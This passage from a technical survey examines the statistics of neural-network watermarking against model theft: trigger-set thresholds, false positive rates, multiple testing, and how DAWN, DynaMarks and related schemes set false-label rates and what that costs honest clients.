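Both thresholds are for the 0.1% significance level with ten classes. The figures assume that a copy keeps or loses each trigger independently of the others. If it tends to lose them together, its number of matches varies more than the binomial distribution predicts, and the test's power can be quite different.

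### Why the chance of a match is 1/C

Only one of the two justifications for the figure 1/C holds up. The one that fails, from Adi and colleagues, assumes that a model gives random answers to inputs that have no correct label, with every class equally likely. Real networks heavily favor some classes. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed 10 million random inputs to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The network assigned 99.6% of them to one class and none to five others. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 assigned 94.3% to one class and none to 49 others.

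Poursiami and colleagues give the sounder argument, which treats the owner's labels as random rather than the suspect's answers. Because the owner draws each label independently, a match on one trigger does not change the probability of a match on the next. The number of matches is therefore exactly binomial, even for a network that puts 99.6% of all inputs in one class.

The argument holds only if neither the suspect model nor the key influenced the other. A claimant who studies other models before choosing triggers breaks this condition, and a p-value alone cannot reveal that.

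If the owner draws labels only from the wrong classes, as Kim and colleagues do for relabelled photographs, using 1/(C − 1) for every trigger gives a safe upper limit, whatever the suspect model's accuracy.

### Where 1/C is the wrong chance

When all trigger images share one target class, their labels contain one random draw instead of one per image. Suppose the owner labels 50 noise images "airplane" and tests an independent model that calls every noise image an airplane. The model matches all 50 labels, so the formula gives a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰, but if the owner picked the class at random, the real chance of this result was one in ten. If the owner picked it for some other reason, there may be no meaningful probability to calculate.

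A shared pattern does similar damage when the labels are not separate random draws. If an unmarked model reads a line above a handwritten 1 as a 7, it is likely to do so on most of the stamped digits, and 50 stamped digits are then closer to one observation than to 50. The effect on the spread is easy to work out. If p is the chance of a match and c is the correlation between any two matches, the variance of M is

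K · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (K − 1) · c)

With K = 50, p = 0.1 and no correlation, the standard deviation is 2.1, so 14 matches are more than four standard deviations above the expected five. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 5.2, so the same 14 matches are 1.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which is not remarkable.

An independent model is more likely to match a trigger's label by chance when that label is a plausible second choice. Le Merrer and colleagues allow for this by setting the chance of a match at one half for their triggers near the decision boundary. With 50 such triggers, the threshold at the 0.1% level is 37 matches, compared with 14 if the chance were 1/10. An independent model would typically match 25, so an owner who wrongly used 1/10 would get a p-value of about 10⁻¹² against it.

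The general formula replaces 1/C with ρ, the trigger accuracy of an independent model. *Evolutionary Trigger Set Generation for DNN Black-Box Watermarking* (2019) notes that a high ρ for unmarked models makes the proof of ownership inconclusive at best. If the labels are not drawn at random, the owner has to measure ρ, which may differ between independent models.

### Checking the false positive rate

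Poursiami and colleagues checked their test with 36,000 negative trials on each of four datasets. In each trial they tested a classifier, either unmarked or marked with some other key, against a trigger set from an unrelated key, so any success was a false positive. They used 50 triggers throughout.

| Dataset | Classes | Threshold, 1% level | Exact rate | Observed | Threshold, 0.1% level | Exact rate | Observed |
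|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.925% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| Clothing | 10 | 11 | 0.935% | 0.966% | 14 | 0.029% | 0.042% |
| Spoken letters | 26 | 7 | 0.291% | 0.281% | 8 | 0.061% | 0.067% |
| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 16 | 0.573% | 0.547% | 18 | 0.077% | 0.056% |

The observed false-positive rates are close to the exact ones. The largest relative differences are at the stricter level on the two image datasets, where the trials produced about 5 and 15 false positives and theory predicts about 10. Differences of this size are within ordinary chance variation. Since the formula is exact for uniformly drawn labels, the trials mainly confirm that the software generates keys and counts matches correctly.

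The trials also average over many keys, whereas an owner commits to one key and may use it for years. In the extreme case where every independent model labels all 50 triggers "frog", each model matches exactly as many triggers as the key has "frog" labels. About 99% of keys have ten or fewer such labels and never produce a false positive at the 1% level. The remaining 0.935% produce a false positive for every independent model. The average false-positive rate over keys is right, but it does not protect the developers of independent models if the owner holds one of these bad keys.

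The same problem undermines a threshold that Choi and colleagues calculate. They derive the labels from the owner's digital signature and conclude that, with 100 triggers and ten classes, the probability of reaching 14 matches by chance is below 10⁻⁷. In their calculation, independent models average ten matches with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their unmarked network heavily favours one class, so this is correct for it only if about ten of the 100 labels belong to that class. If the labels behave like random draws, there is a 12.4% probability that 14 or more belong to it, and the network would then match nearly all of those. Choi and colleagues add that match rates are typically higher in practice and that 90% would leave no doubt. A 90% threshold is much safer.

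Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how much the choice of key affects the false positive rate for a different kind of watermark, which providers hide in generated text and images. They tested 1,000 keys per method on unmarked material at an advertised false positive rate of 1%. For several text watermarks, between 14% and 17% of keys had an actual rate above 1.5% on at least one dataset, although the average over keys was still at or below 1%.

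Their remedy also works for trigger sets, because it requires only a p-value that is valid on average over keys. Suppose the owner accepts a claim only when the p-value is at most a · d, for two small numbers a and d. The average false positive rate over keys is then at most a · d. If more than a share d of the keys had a rate above a, the average would exceed a · d. So at least a share 1 − d of the keys have a false positive rate of at most a.

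For an overall risk of 1%, Dao and colleagues set a and d to 0.5% each, which gives a cutoff of 0.0025%. With 50 triggers and ten classes, the threshold rises from 11 matches to 16. A copy that matches each trigger with probability 0.4 passes about 90% of the time, compared with 99.8% at the threshold of 11.

An owner who expects independent models to predict one class more often than others can also randomly assign the labels so that each class appears equally often. With 50 triggers and ten classes, each class is the label for five triggers, so a model that always predicts "frog" matches exactly five. The labels are then not strictly independent of one another, so the binomial formula is an approximation.

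### The tolerated error rate

Owners often state the threshold as a tolerated error rate e, meaning the suspect model may miss at most e · K of the K triggers, rounded down. A threshold of 14 matches out of 50 allows 36 misses, so e is 0.72.

An e this high is safe when there are many classes. Szyller and colleagues give an example with 256 classes, a trigger set of 70 and an e of 0.8, which lets a suspect model miss 56 triggers and requires it to match only 14. An independent model that matches each label with probability 1/256 would match about 0.3 of the 70 on average. Its chance of matching 14 or more is about 2⁻⁶⁴·⁸, or 3 in 10²⁰, which agrees with the limit of 2⁻⁶⁴ that Szyller and colleagues state.

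Two limits constrain e. It has to be larger than the share of triggers that a real surrogate misses, or the owner will fail to recognise copies. It also has to be smaller than the share that an independent model misses on average. With m classes, that share is

(m − 1) / m

The paper prints this limit as (1 − m)/m, which is negative and would rule out every possible e. The correct limit is (m − 1)/m, which is 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.996 for 256. An independent model would pass about half the time if e were close to this limit, so e has to be lower, by an amount that depends on the size of the trigger set.

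With a match chance of one half, an owner can tolerate far fewer errors. Le Merrer and colleagues give the maximum at the 5% level as 42 errors out of 100 triggers, or 6 out of 20. The exact probabilities of getting at most that many errors by chance are 6.7% and 5.8%, slightly above 5%. Their algorithm, however, requires strictly fewer errors than the stated number, and the probabilities for at most 41 or 5 errors are 4.4% and 2.1%. The procedure is therefore sound, although the stated maximums are one too high.

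Szyller and colleagues' figure of 2⁻⁶⁴ depends heavily on the chance of a match being 1/256, which they assume for simplicity. Their system makes a false answer by shuffling the probabilities of the classes that the owner's model ranks highest. The false label is therefore often a plausible second choice, and an independent model that mislabels the photograph may well give the same label. Their own 256-class model labelled 74.4% of test photographs correctly, so a comparable independent model would mislabel about a quarter. If one in five of those errors matched the false label, the chance of a match would be about 5%. The probability of 14 matches out of 70 would then be roughly 1 in 120,000, which is still strong evidence but more than 10¹⁴ times the stated probability.

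### How many triggers are enough

The required number of triggers depends on the tolerated error rate, the number of classes and the acceptable chance of a false success. Owners want to use no more triggers than required, because each extra one is another exception for the network to memorise or another false answer from the service.

Adi and colleagues derive a minimum size from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance. Consider |T| independent trials that each succeed with probability p. The probability that the observed share of successes exceeds p by t or more is at most

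exp(−2 · |T| · t²)

In their notation |L| is the number of classes and ε is the tolerated error rate, so p is 1/|L| and the claim succeeds if the share of matches is at least 1 − ε. The gap that luck has to bridge is t = 1 − ε − 1/|L|. To keep the probability at or below 2⁻ⁿ, the exponent 2 · |T| · t² has to be at least n · ln 2, and therefore

|T| ≥ n · ln 2 / (2 · (1 − ε − 1/|L|)²)

Adi and colleagues print a different bound, whose denominator is 1/|L| + ε − 1, without the square or the factor of 2. This denominator is negative for any sensible ε. With n = 64, ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the bound gives a minimum of about −55 triggers, which any trigger set satisfies.

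For the same values, t = 0.8 and the derived bound gives 44.36 ÷ 1.28 = 34.7, so the owner would need 35 triggers under this bound, but the exact binomial formula shows that 24 are enough. With 24 triggers, the suspect may miss two, and the chance that an independent model matches at least 22 is 2.3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is below the target of 2⁻⁶⁴ (5.4 × 10⁻²⁰). With 23 triggers, the suspect may still miss two, but the chance that an independent model matches at least 21 is 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is too high.

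Hoeffding's inequality is safe here but requires more triggers than necessary, because it ignores how rare chance matches are when there are many classes. At 35 triggers, the actual probability of a false success is about 2⁻⁹⁴. With 1,000 classes, the inequality requires 28 triggers, although the probability of matching seven out of seven by chance is 10⁻²¹. A computer can calculate the exact sum almost instantly, so an owner has little reason to use the inequality except as a quick check.

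Adi and colleagues used 100 triggers, far more than a tolerance of 10% requires. The extra triggers allow a higher tolerance. With ten classes, a suspect model could miss 54 of the 100 and the chance of a false success would still be below 2⁻⁶⁴. An owner who expects thieves to damage the watermark would do better to plan for such a tolerance than to require 90% of the labels to match.

### Testing many watermarks

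The more tests an owner runs, the more likely it is that one will match by chance. This matters most for services that watermark their answers. Szyller and colleagues register a separate trigger set for each client, and a match with any one set is enough to establish ownership. An owner who does not know which client trained a suspect model would test it against every set.

The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the union bound). If an owner tests N watermarks, each at level α, the chance of any false success is therefore at most N · α. Testing each watermark at α/N instead keeps the overall risk at or below α. This rule, called the Bonferroni correction, holds even if the tests are related.

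If a service has 10,000 clients, ten classes and 50 triggers per client, a test at the 0.1% level requires 14 matches, and an independent model would reach that threshold by luck for about three clients. Keeping the risk at 0.1% across all clients requires running each test at 10⁻⁷, which raises the threshold to 20 matches. The power against a copy that matches each trigger with probability 0.4 then falls from 97% to about 55%. With 100 triggers per client, the threshold at 10⁻⁷ is 29 matches, and the power rises to about 99%.

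Szyller and colleagues' target of 2⁻⁶⁴ is low enough that the overall risk stays small after the correction. With a billion clients, that risk would be at most about 1 in 18 billion, as long as the assumed match chance is right.

N has to include every test that could have led to an accusation. If a client's trigger set grows and the owner registers several versions, each version tested adds to N, as does each additional suspect model. If the owner runs thousands of tests and shows a judge only the successful one, its p-value is much weaker evidence than it appears. But if server logs pointed to one client before any testing began, the owner can test that client's trigger set alone and needs no correction for the others.

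The correction accounts only for chance matches. Szyller and colleagues' system answers a given query the same way for every client, so two clients who submit the same public photographs receive the same false labels. A surrogate trained by one of them would also match part of the other's trigger set, so the test could attribute a genuine copy to the wrong client.

### Thresholds from reference models

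When the labels are not random draws, the owner or the judge can train unmarked reference models and count the triggers they match. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues did this for 11 watermarking schemes in *SoK* (2021). They generated 100 keys of 100 triggers or bits each and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then fitted a normal distribution to the results and set each threshold so that an unmarked model should exceed it 5% of the time. When a scheme's settings affected the threshold, they reported the highest one.

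| Triggers | Labels | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Threshold, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | Random | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Photographs with a stamped pattern | One class | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Photographs with added noise | One class | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Entangled watermarks | One class | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Images near the decision boundary | The true labels | 53.3% | 71.6% |

For the abstract pictures, with 100 random labels and ten classes, the normal approximation to the binomial gives a threshold of 14.9%, almost exactly what Lukas and colleagues measured. The threshold for the noisy photographs is more than three times as high, so an owner who relied on 1/C would have claimed models that were not copied. On ImageNet, the threshold for the near-boundary images exceeds even the assumed one half, despite the 1,000 classes.

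The normal curve fits poorly when matches are very rare. On ImageNet the threshold for abstract pictures is 0.7%, so one match out of 100 would pass. With uniformly drawn labels, an independent model has a 9.5% chance of at least one match, nearly twice the intended 5%. The exact binomial formula avoids this error and would require two matches.

A judge can also use copies as reference models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, compare three rules:

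- The independent rule takes the highest trigger accuracy among several independent models. The threshold is low, so copies rarely escape, but another innocent model may exceed it.
- The extracted rule takes the lowest trigger accuracy among several surrogates that the judge has trained on the owner's model. This protects innocent developers best, but a thief can escape by weakening the mark a little more than the judge did.
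- The mixed rule averages the trigger accuracies of both kinds of model.

Suppose three independent models match 6%, 10% and 14% of the triggers, and three surrogates match 40%, 60% and 80%. The threshold is then 14% if set at the highest independent rate, 40% if set at the lowest surrogate rate, and 35% under the mixed rule, which averages all six. Liu and colleagues consider the mixed rule the most sensible in practice. But an average does not correspond to any particular false positive rate, and it shifts if the judge trains more models of one kind than the other.

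They also argue that one threshold should apply to all claims and that the judge should fix it before receiving any. The judge therefore has to train a marked model and generate a trigger set for it, as an owner would. Setting the threshold this way prevents the judge from adjusting it to suit a case, but it takes a lot of computing, and the judge's model may not resemble the one in dispute.

Each reference model takes a full training run, so few are trained and the estimates are coarse. Hu and colleagues used 20 unmarked models and reported how often their test recognised marked ones at a false positive rate of 5%, or one unmarked model in 20. They preferred this measure to average p-values, which they found could be unstable between training runs. But 20 models are too few to distinguish a false positive rate of 5% from one that is somewhat lower or much higher. Even if the test had flagged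 none of the 20, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

The same limit applies to a p-value computed from reference models. Dao and colleagues use the standard formula, which adds one to the number of reference results at least as extreme as the suspect's and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of reference models. The p-value therefore can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% with 20 models and 3.2% with 30. Reaching 0.1% would take 999 reference models, but a test on 50 random labels can reach that level without any.

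Adding reference models does not help if the suspect model is of a different kind. Dao and colleagues calibrated the detector of SynthID, Google's text watermark, on ordinary web pages. The detector kept to its advertised false positive rate of 1% on other pages from the same collection, but on Python code it wrongly flagged over a third of the unmarked samples on average. Lukas and colleagues similarly warn that an independent, adversarially trained model would match more of the near-boundary images than ordinary reference models do.

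## Setting the rate of false labels when a service marks its own answers

A prediction service that marks its answers must take its triggers from the inputs clients send, so it can control how many it gets only through the false-label rate r. If r is too low, a thief's surrogate learns too few triggers for the statistical test, and if r is too high, honest clients get noticeably worse service. DAWN (Dynamic Adversarial Watermarking of Neural Networks), which Szyller and colleagues first posted in 2019, includes a method for choosing r.

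### How DAWN picks the queries and the labels

For each query x, the owner's model computes its honest answer, a list of probabilities with one entry per class. DAWN then takes these steps before anything goes back to the client:

1. It computes a keyed hash of x, using a secret key that belongs to this model. The result is a 256-bit number that looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same x.
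2. It splits the hash into two halves of 128 bits each.
3. It reads the first half as a number and compares it with r · 2¹²⁸. If the number is smaller, the answer will be false. Otherwise the client gets the honest answer.
4. For a false answer, it uses the second half as the key for a shuffle of the highest class probabilities, and returns the shuffled list.

The first half of the hash is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2¹²⁸, so it falls below r · 2¹²⁸ with probability r. The inputs that receive false labels, together with those labels, become that client's trigger set.

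Suppose the model's original output for a handwritten 7 is 0.90 for "7", 0.06 for "1", 0.03 for "9" and 0.01 for "2". After the shuffle, the client might see 0.90 for "1" and 0.03 for "7". The shuffle only reorders the probabilities, so the highest is still 0.90 and the client can't use a low value to detect the false label.

DAWN shuffles only the highest probabilities because in a task with hundreds of classes most of the others are practically zero. The length of the key also limits how many classes can be shuffled into every possible order. With a 128-bit key the limit is 34, because 34 classes can be ordered in about 3.0 × 10³⁸ ways and there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys.

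A random shuffle of k class probabilities leaves the top class in first place one time in k. The service then returns the model's honest label, and the query cannot serve as a trigger, because Szyller and colleagues have the judge check that every trigger's label differs from the honest one. With five classes in the shuffle, a service would lose a fifth of its intended triggers unless it reshuffled whenever the top class stayed first.

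### The same answer for everyone

The answers have to be deterministic, because a thief expects a classifier to label the same picture the same way each time. If DAWN drew a new random number for every query, a thief could send each picture three times and keep the majority label, which would nearly always be the model's unaltered prediction. A hash gives the same result for every repetition and every account, so the service doesn't have to look up its earlier answers.

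Changing a single pixel changes the whole hash, so a thief could send a picture along with several slightly altered versions and discard the picture if the labels disagree. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose hashing a simplified description of the picture. The service runs the picture through the model as far as a middle layer, compares each feature there with its median over the training data, and writes 1 if it is above and 0 if it is below. With 100 features, this gives a string of 100 bits that small alterations usually leave unchanged.

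However, an altered picture keeps its string only if all 100 bits stay the same. If each bit had a 0.1% chance of flipping, about 10% of the altered pictures would get a new string, and almost all of those would get the honest label. Szyller and colleagues sent ten altered versions of each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits, 121 of which were triggers. For the triggers, the string and the model's label both stayed the same in 85 to 93% of cases when the alterations were small, and in 74% when they were largest. In their other experiments, they hashed the raw picture, which does not test the mapping.

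Honest clients receive false labels at the same rate as thieves because the decision to return a false label depends only on the input and the key. Marking only suspicious accounts would spare honest clients, but the same input could then get different answers on different accounts. A thief with one suspected and one unsuspected account could send the same pictures from both and discard every picture on which the answers differ.

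It would also require the service to recognise thieves, which has become harder. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a different defence for language models, notes that copying attacks increasingly use queries that resemble normal use. In its tests, even detectors that examine whole sessions remained vulnerable when the thief spread queries over several sessions.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless advise AI companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers. The agencies want to make the harvested data less valuable, whereas DAWN is designed to leave evidence in the copy.

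### From the required confidence to a rate

The owner starts from the test that a suspect model will have to face and works backwards:

1. Choose the largest acceptable chance of a false success, and divide it by the number of clients whose trigger sets the owner may test.
2. Choose the tolerated error rate e.
3. Use the binomial formula, with the number of classes, to find the smallest trigger set that meets these requirements. Call its size |T|.
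4. Estimate N, the number of queries that a thief needs to train a usable surrogate.
5. Set r = |T| / N.

Szyller and colleagues print the last formula inverted, as N/|T|. For their handwritten-digit service, that would give a rate of 235, but a rate of false labels cannot exceed 1. The rates in their table are |T|/N.

For that service, which distinguishes ten digits, the target is an overall chance of 2⁻⁶⁴ that any test succeeds by luck with one million clients. Each test may therefore succeed by luck with probability at most 10⁻⁶ × 2⁻⁶⁴, or 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. The tolerated error rate is 0.5, so with 109 triggers a suspect model has to match at least 55. An independent model that matches each label with probability 1/10 does so with probability 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶, which is within the limit. An earlier study of model extraction had copied such a network with 25,600 queries, so the rate of false labels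 is set to 109 ÷ 25,600, or 0.426%.

A set of 107 triggers would also just meet the limit. A set of 108 would not, because the suspect could miss 54 and would need only 54 matches. Every size from 109 up is large enough.

Szyller and colleagues calculate rates for six models in this way. The accuracy lost, in the last column, is r times the model's test accuracy:

| Task and network | Classes | Queries N | Triggers | Rate r | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
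|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small | 10 | 25,600 | 109 | 0.426% | 0.42 |
| Traffic signs, small | 43 | 25,520 | 47 | 0.184% | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 10 | 160,000 | 109 | 0.068% | 0.06 |
| Traffic signs, large | 43 | 100,000 | 47 | 0.047% | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 10 | 100,000 | 109 | 0.109% | 0.10 |
| Assorted objects, large | 256 | 100,000 | 27 | 0.027% | 0.02 |

Returning false labels at rate r lowers accuracy by about r times the model's original accuracy, because a false label adds an error only where the model's original answer was right. The actual loss is slightly smaller, since the shuffle sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

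The rate of false labels, r, is highest where a task has few classes and a thief needs few queries. It also depends heavily on how much confidence the owner demands, and a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of a false accusation is a very strict limit. If the digit service still had a million clients but accepted an overall chance of one in a thousand, 37 triggers would be enough and r could fall to 0.14%.

Underestimating the match chance has the opposite effect. DAWN's false labels are often plausible second choices, so an independent model might match about 5% of them on the 256-class task, rather than the 1/256 used in the formula. The owner would then need 67 triggers instead of 27, which would raise r from 0.027% to a still very low 0.067%.

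The estimate of N is less certain, because it comes from attacks researchers have already tried. If a thief finds a way to copy the digit service with half as many queries, the surrogate will contain only about 55 triggers. The chance of a false success across a million clients is then about 1 in 40 million, which is much weaker than the target but still fairly strong.

### The rate fixes only an average

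Dividing 109 by 25,600 gives the rate at which a thief collects 109 triggers on average. The actual number varies, because each distinct query has its own chance of falling below the cutoff. Szyller and colleagues do not work out how much this matters, but the binomial distribution gives the answer. With 25,600 different queries at a rate of 0.426%, the number of triggers has a mean of 109 and a standard deviation of

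√(25,600 × 0.00426 × 0.99574) ≈ 10.4

Nearly half of thieves would therefore collect fewer than the 109 triggers that the calculation requires. To give a thief at least 109 with 99% probability, the service needs a mean of about 135, or a rate r of 0.53%. This rate gives every client about a quarter more false answers and exceeds the 0.5% that Szyller and colleagues describe as the ceiling for any model.

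An owner has little reason to accept this trade-off, because a shortfall in triggers weakens the evidence so little. About one thief in a hundred would collect 85 triggers or fewer. With 85, a suspect has to match 43, and an independent model does so with probability 4.4 × 10⁻²¹. Multiplied by a million clients, that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or 2⁻⁴⁸ instead of 2⁻⁶⁴. The odds against a false match are still more than 200 trillion to one. A service that aimed for one in a thousand would have less margin and should allow for the variation in the number of triggers.

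Some of this variation is visible in the experiments of Szyller and colleagues. The trigger accuracies they report for their three large networks are consistent with trigger-set sizes of 101, 51 and 31, compared with planned averages of 109, 47 and 27. All three sizes are within one standard deviation of the planned average.

The figures for two of the small networks imply 13 triggers for the digits and 113 for the traffic signs, but the planned averages were 109 and 47. Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps of more than nine standard deviations, so those two experiments probably used different rates from the ones in the table. Even with only 13 triggers, an independent model would match all of them with a probability of just 10⁻¹³, or 10⁻⁷ after allowing for a million clients.

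### What the surrogates learned

Szyller and colleagues then attacked their own services. They copied the small networks with a method that starts from a few genuine images and alters them to make further queries, guided by the surrogate trained so far. To copy the large networks, they sent 100,000 ordinary photographs and used the answers to retrain a network already trained to recognise objects.

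| Task and network | Owner's model | Surrogate without marking | Surrogate with marking | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small | 98.7% | 95% | 78.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, small | 91.5% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 84.5% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Traffic signs, large | 98.4% | 97.4% | 97.7% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 94.7% | 88.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
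| Assorted objects, large | 74.6% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 93.5% |

The first three columns of percentages are test accuracies. Every surrogate returned more than half of the false labels, so with e at 0.5 the owner's claim would succeed against all six. The margin varies, and for the large traffic-sign network, the later experiments in the same paper start from a trigger accuracy of 72.5% instead of 100%, with the same test accuracy.

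The false labels hardly affected the surrogate's test accuracy in five of the six cases, but the digit surrogate fell from 95% to 79%. The share of false labels cannot explain this drop by itself. When Szyller and colleagues trained the same network on all 60,000 genuine training digits with 250 false labels, a share of 0.42%, it reached 97%.

The attack method may explain the fall in accuracy. It starts with only 100 genuine digits, ten of each, and builds all later queries from them. At a rate of 0.426%, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 100 gets a false label, and such an early error could mislead the later rounds. The fall could also be chance variation in a single training run. Either way, the thief bears the loss, and DAWN is not designed to keep surrogates accurate.

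Szyller and colleagues estimate that testing one client's trigger set on the 256-class model takes a quarter of a second, so testing 100,000 clients takes seven hours on a single graphics processor. Screening every client with five triggers first, and running the full test only on those that match, cuts this to an hour and a quarter.

### A thief with many accounts

A thief who divides the queries among several accounts receives the same false labels as one who uses a single account, because the hash does not depend on the account. The mark in the surrogate is therefore just as strong. However, each account has a smaller trigger set, which weakens the evidence against that account.

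For the 256-class model, the owner needs 27 triggers per client. An account that sends 100,000 queries collects that many when r is 0.027%. If 35 accounts split those queries, each sends about 2,857 and collects fewer than one trigger on average. To give every account 27, the service has to multiply r by 35, which makes it 0.945%. On this basis, Szyller and colleagues state that they could identify 35 colluders while keeping the loss below 1%. The digit service would need a rate of 15% for the same number of colluders.

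The DAWN paper assumes that real collusion will involve a few tens of clients at most, and suggests that services ask for a verified phone number or credit card to stop one person from opening many accounts. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged roughly 670 exchanges per fraudulent account. Those were conversations with a language model, to which DAWN's shuffle of class probabilities does not apply, but they show how few queries each account may make. To collect 27 triggers from 670 queries, an account would have to receive false answers 4% of the time. With ten classes and 109 triggers, the rate would be 16%.

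The owner can avoid raising r by pooling the trigger sets of accounts that belong together, which restores the full set. The owner has to choose these accounts using evidence other than the matches, such as shared payment details, network addresses or query patterns, which could narrow the choice to a few groups. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose 35 accounts from a million, so a result found by searching through them could not remain significant after correction for multiple testing.

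Thieves try to hide these connections. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies they accuse send requests through several cloud providers, resellers that automatically hide the user's identity, and a grey market of proxies. A reseller's account may also mix a thief's queries with those of honest customers. A match with that account's trigger set would then show where the data came from, but not who trained the copy.

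### A trial on language services

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried the same kind of marking outside image classification. They imitated two services built on BERT, a language model that developers train further for particular tasks. One service sorts pairs of sentences into three classes, according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The other finds the answer to a question in a passage of text.

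They marked 0.1% of queries. For the three-class service, they rearranged the probabilities so that a different class always came first. For the question service, they returned a single word with little or no overlap with the real answer. The thief's queries combined sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia with partly random hypotheses or questions. The thief sent 392,702 queries to the three-class service and 87,599 to the question service, which gives about 393 and 88 triggers.

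| Service, and what the thief trained on | Marked? | Passes through the data | Score on ordinary examples | False labels returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, probabilities | No | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| Three classes, probabilities | Yes | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% |
| Three classes, probabilities | Yes | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Three classes, top label only | No | 3 | 77.1% | 1.0% |
| Three classes, top label only | Yes | 3 | 76.3% | 55.1% |
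| Three classes, top label only | Yes | 10 | 75.9% | 94.6% |
| Questions | No | 3 | 86.2 | 0.0% |
| Questions | Yes | 3 | 86.3 | 5.7% |
| Questions | Yes | 10 | 84.8 | 74.7% |

The scores for the question service measure overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 100, except in the last column, which counts only exact matches.

A surrogate takes much longer to learn the mark than the task. Three passes were enough for a good surrogate, and further passes made it slightly worse, so a thief has no reason to continue until the mark is strong. With e at 0.5, the question surrogate would escape detection after three passes. Yet it returned about five of the 88 false answers word for word, while the surrogate of the unmarked service returned none. When there are very many possible answers, an owner should allow far more than half of the false answers to be missing.

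With three classes, a result near 53% is harder to interpret. If the service picks one of the two wrong labels at random, the safe upper limit for a chance match is one half, so matching 53% of 393 triggers could be due to chance. The surrogate of the unmarked service matched only 2.8%, but it had learned the service's unaltered answers to the same queries. An independent model would disagree with the service more often on these unusual inputs, so it could match more of the false labels.

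Krishna and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement for the question task. Five models that differed only in their random starting point had an average overlap of 90.4 on ordinary questions and 53.0 on the Wikipedia-based ones. The true chance of a match on the three-class task therefore lies between 2.8% and 50%, and the trial does not determine where. After ten passes, 87% is overwhelming evidence whether that chance is 2.8% or 50%.

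The same experiments show that a low rate is not enough when a thief can copy the service with few queries. For a service that labels film reviews as positive or negative, about 6,700 queries, a tenth of the usual number, produced a surrogate with 89.6% accuracy, compared with the service's 93.1%. With two classes, e has to be well below 0.5. If the owner sets e to 0.2, assumes a match chance of one half and wants the same confidence as in DAWN's calculations, the test needs about 290 triggers. The service would then have to give false answers to 4.3% of queries, which would lower its accuracy by more than the thief loses by copying it.

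### The cost to honest clients

Szyller and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, which is true for the 256-class model, because it already misclassifies 25.6% of test photographs and the marking adds only 0.02 percentage points. The digit network misclassifies only 0.9%, so an extra 0.42 points increases its errors by nearly half. Deliberate errors make up a larger share of all errors when the model is more accurate.

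Average accuracy also doesn't show how a false answer affects the person who receives it. Chakraborty, Xing and colleagues (2022) object in *DynaMarks* that deliberately false answers can be unacceptable in fields such as malware detection and cancer diagnosis. A service that reads a million scans a year with a false-label rate of 0.1% would deliberately give about 1,000 wrong results. The features that hide the marks from thieves also hide them from patients and doctors. Sending the scan again produces the same false result, a slightly different crop probably will too if the mapping works, and the reported confidence gives no warning.

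This objection is decisive for services where a single error can do serious harm. It is much weaker for a service that sorts holiday photographs, where a rare extra mistake is hardly noticeable among the many the model already makes.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose altering the probabilities without changing the top label. When their system, DynaMarks, gives its top class a probability between 0.9 and 1, it moves a random amount between 0.01 and 0.19 to another class. It picks that class at random, using secret odds that depend on the top class. In the worst case, the top class falls from 0.90 to 0.71 and another class rises to 0.29, so the label cannot change. Test accuracy was identical with and without the marking on all three datasets, at 90.72%, 84.98% and 92.40%.

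DynaMarks has no trigger set. The owner sends ordinary test images to the suspect model and compares the spread of its probabilities with those of the original model and the altered version. The test divides the suspect's distance from the original by its distance from the altered version, and a ratio above 1 counts as evidence of copying. Independent models scored 0.19, 0.54 and 0.58 on the three datasets, but one model per dataset is too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably. DynaMarks can run on a customer's own device, where DAWN could not record triggers because the owner never sees the queries.

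The main advantage of DynaMarks is that it leaves the top labels unchanged, but this means that a thief who trains on those labels alone gets exactly the same data as from an unmarked service. Krishna and colleagues found that surrogates trained this way were only slightly less accurate, scoring 91.3% instead of 91.4% on film reviews and 77.1% instead of 77.8% on the three-class task. A service that returns only labels cannot use DynaMarks, while DAWN works with labels or probabilities.

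*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classes DAWN and DynaMarks as dynamic watermarking, in contrast to marks that stay fixed after training. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a more recent system of this kind, also returns false labels but does not spread them evenly. It uses secret trigger images made by joining ordinary pictures. For each query, the service calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1 from the features of the query and the triggers. It mixes the model's original answer with a typical answer for the owner's chosen class, giving the latter more weight as s rises, and with probability s^β it switches entirely to the chosen class.

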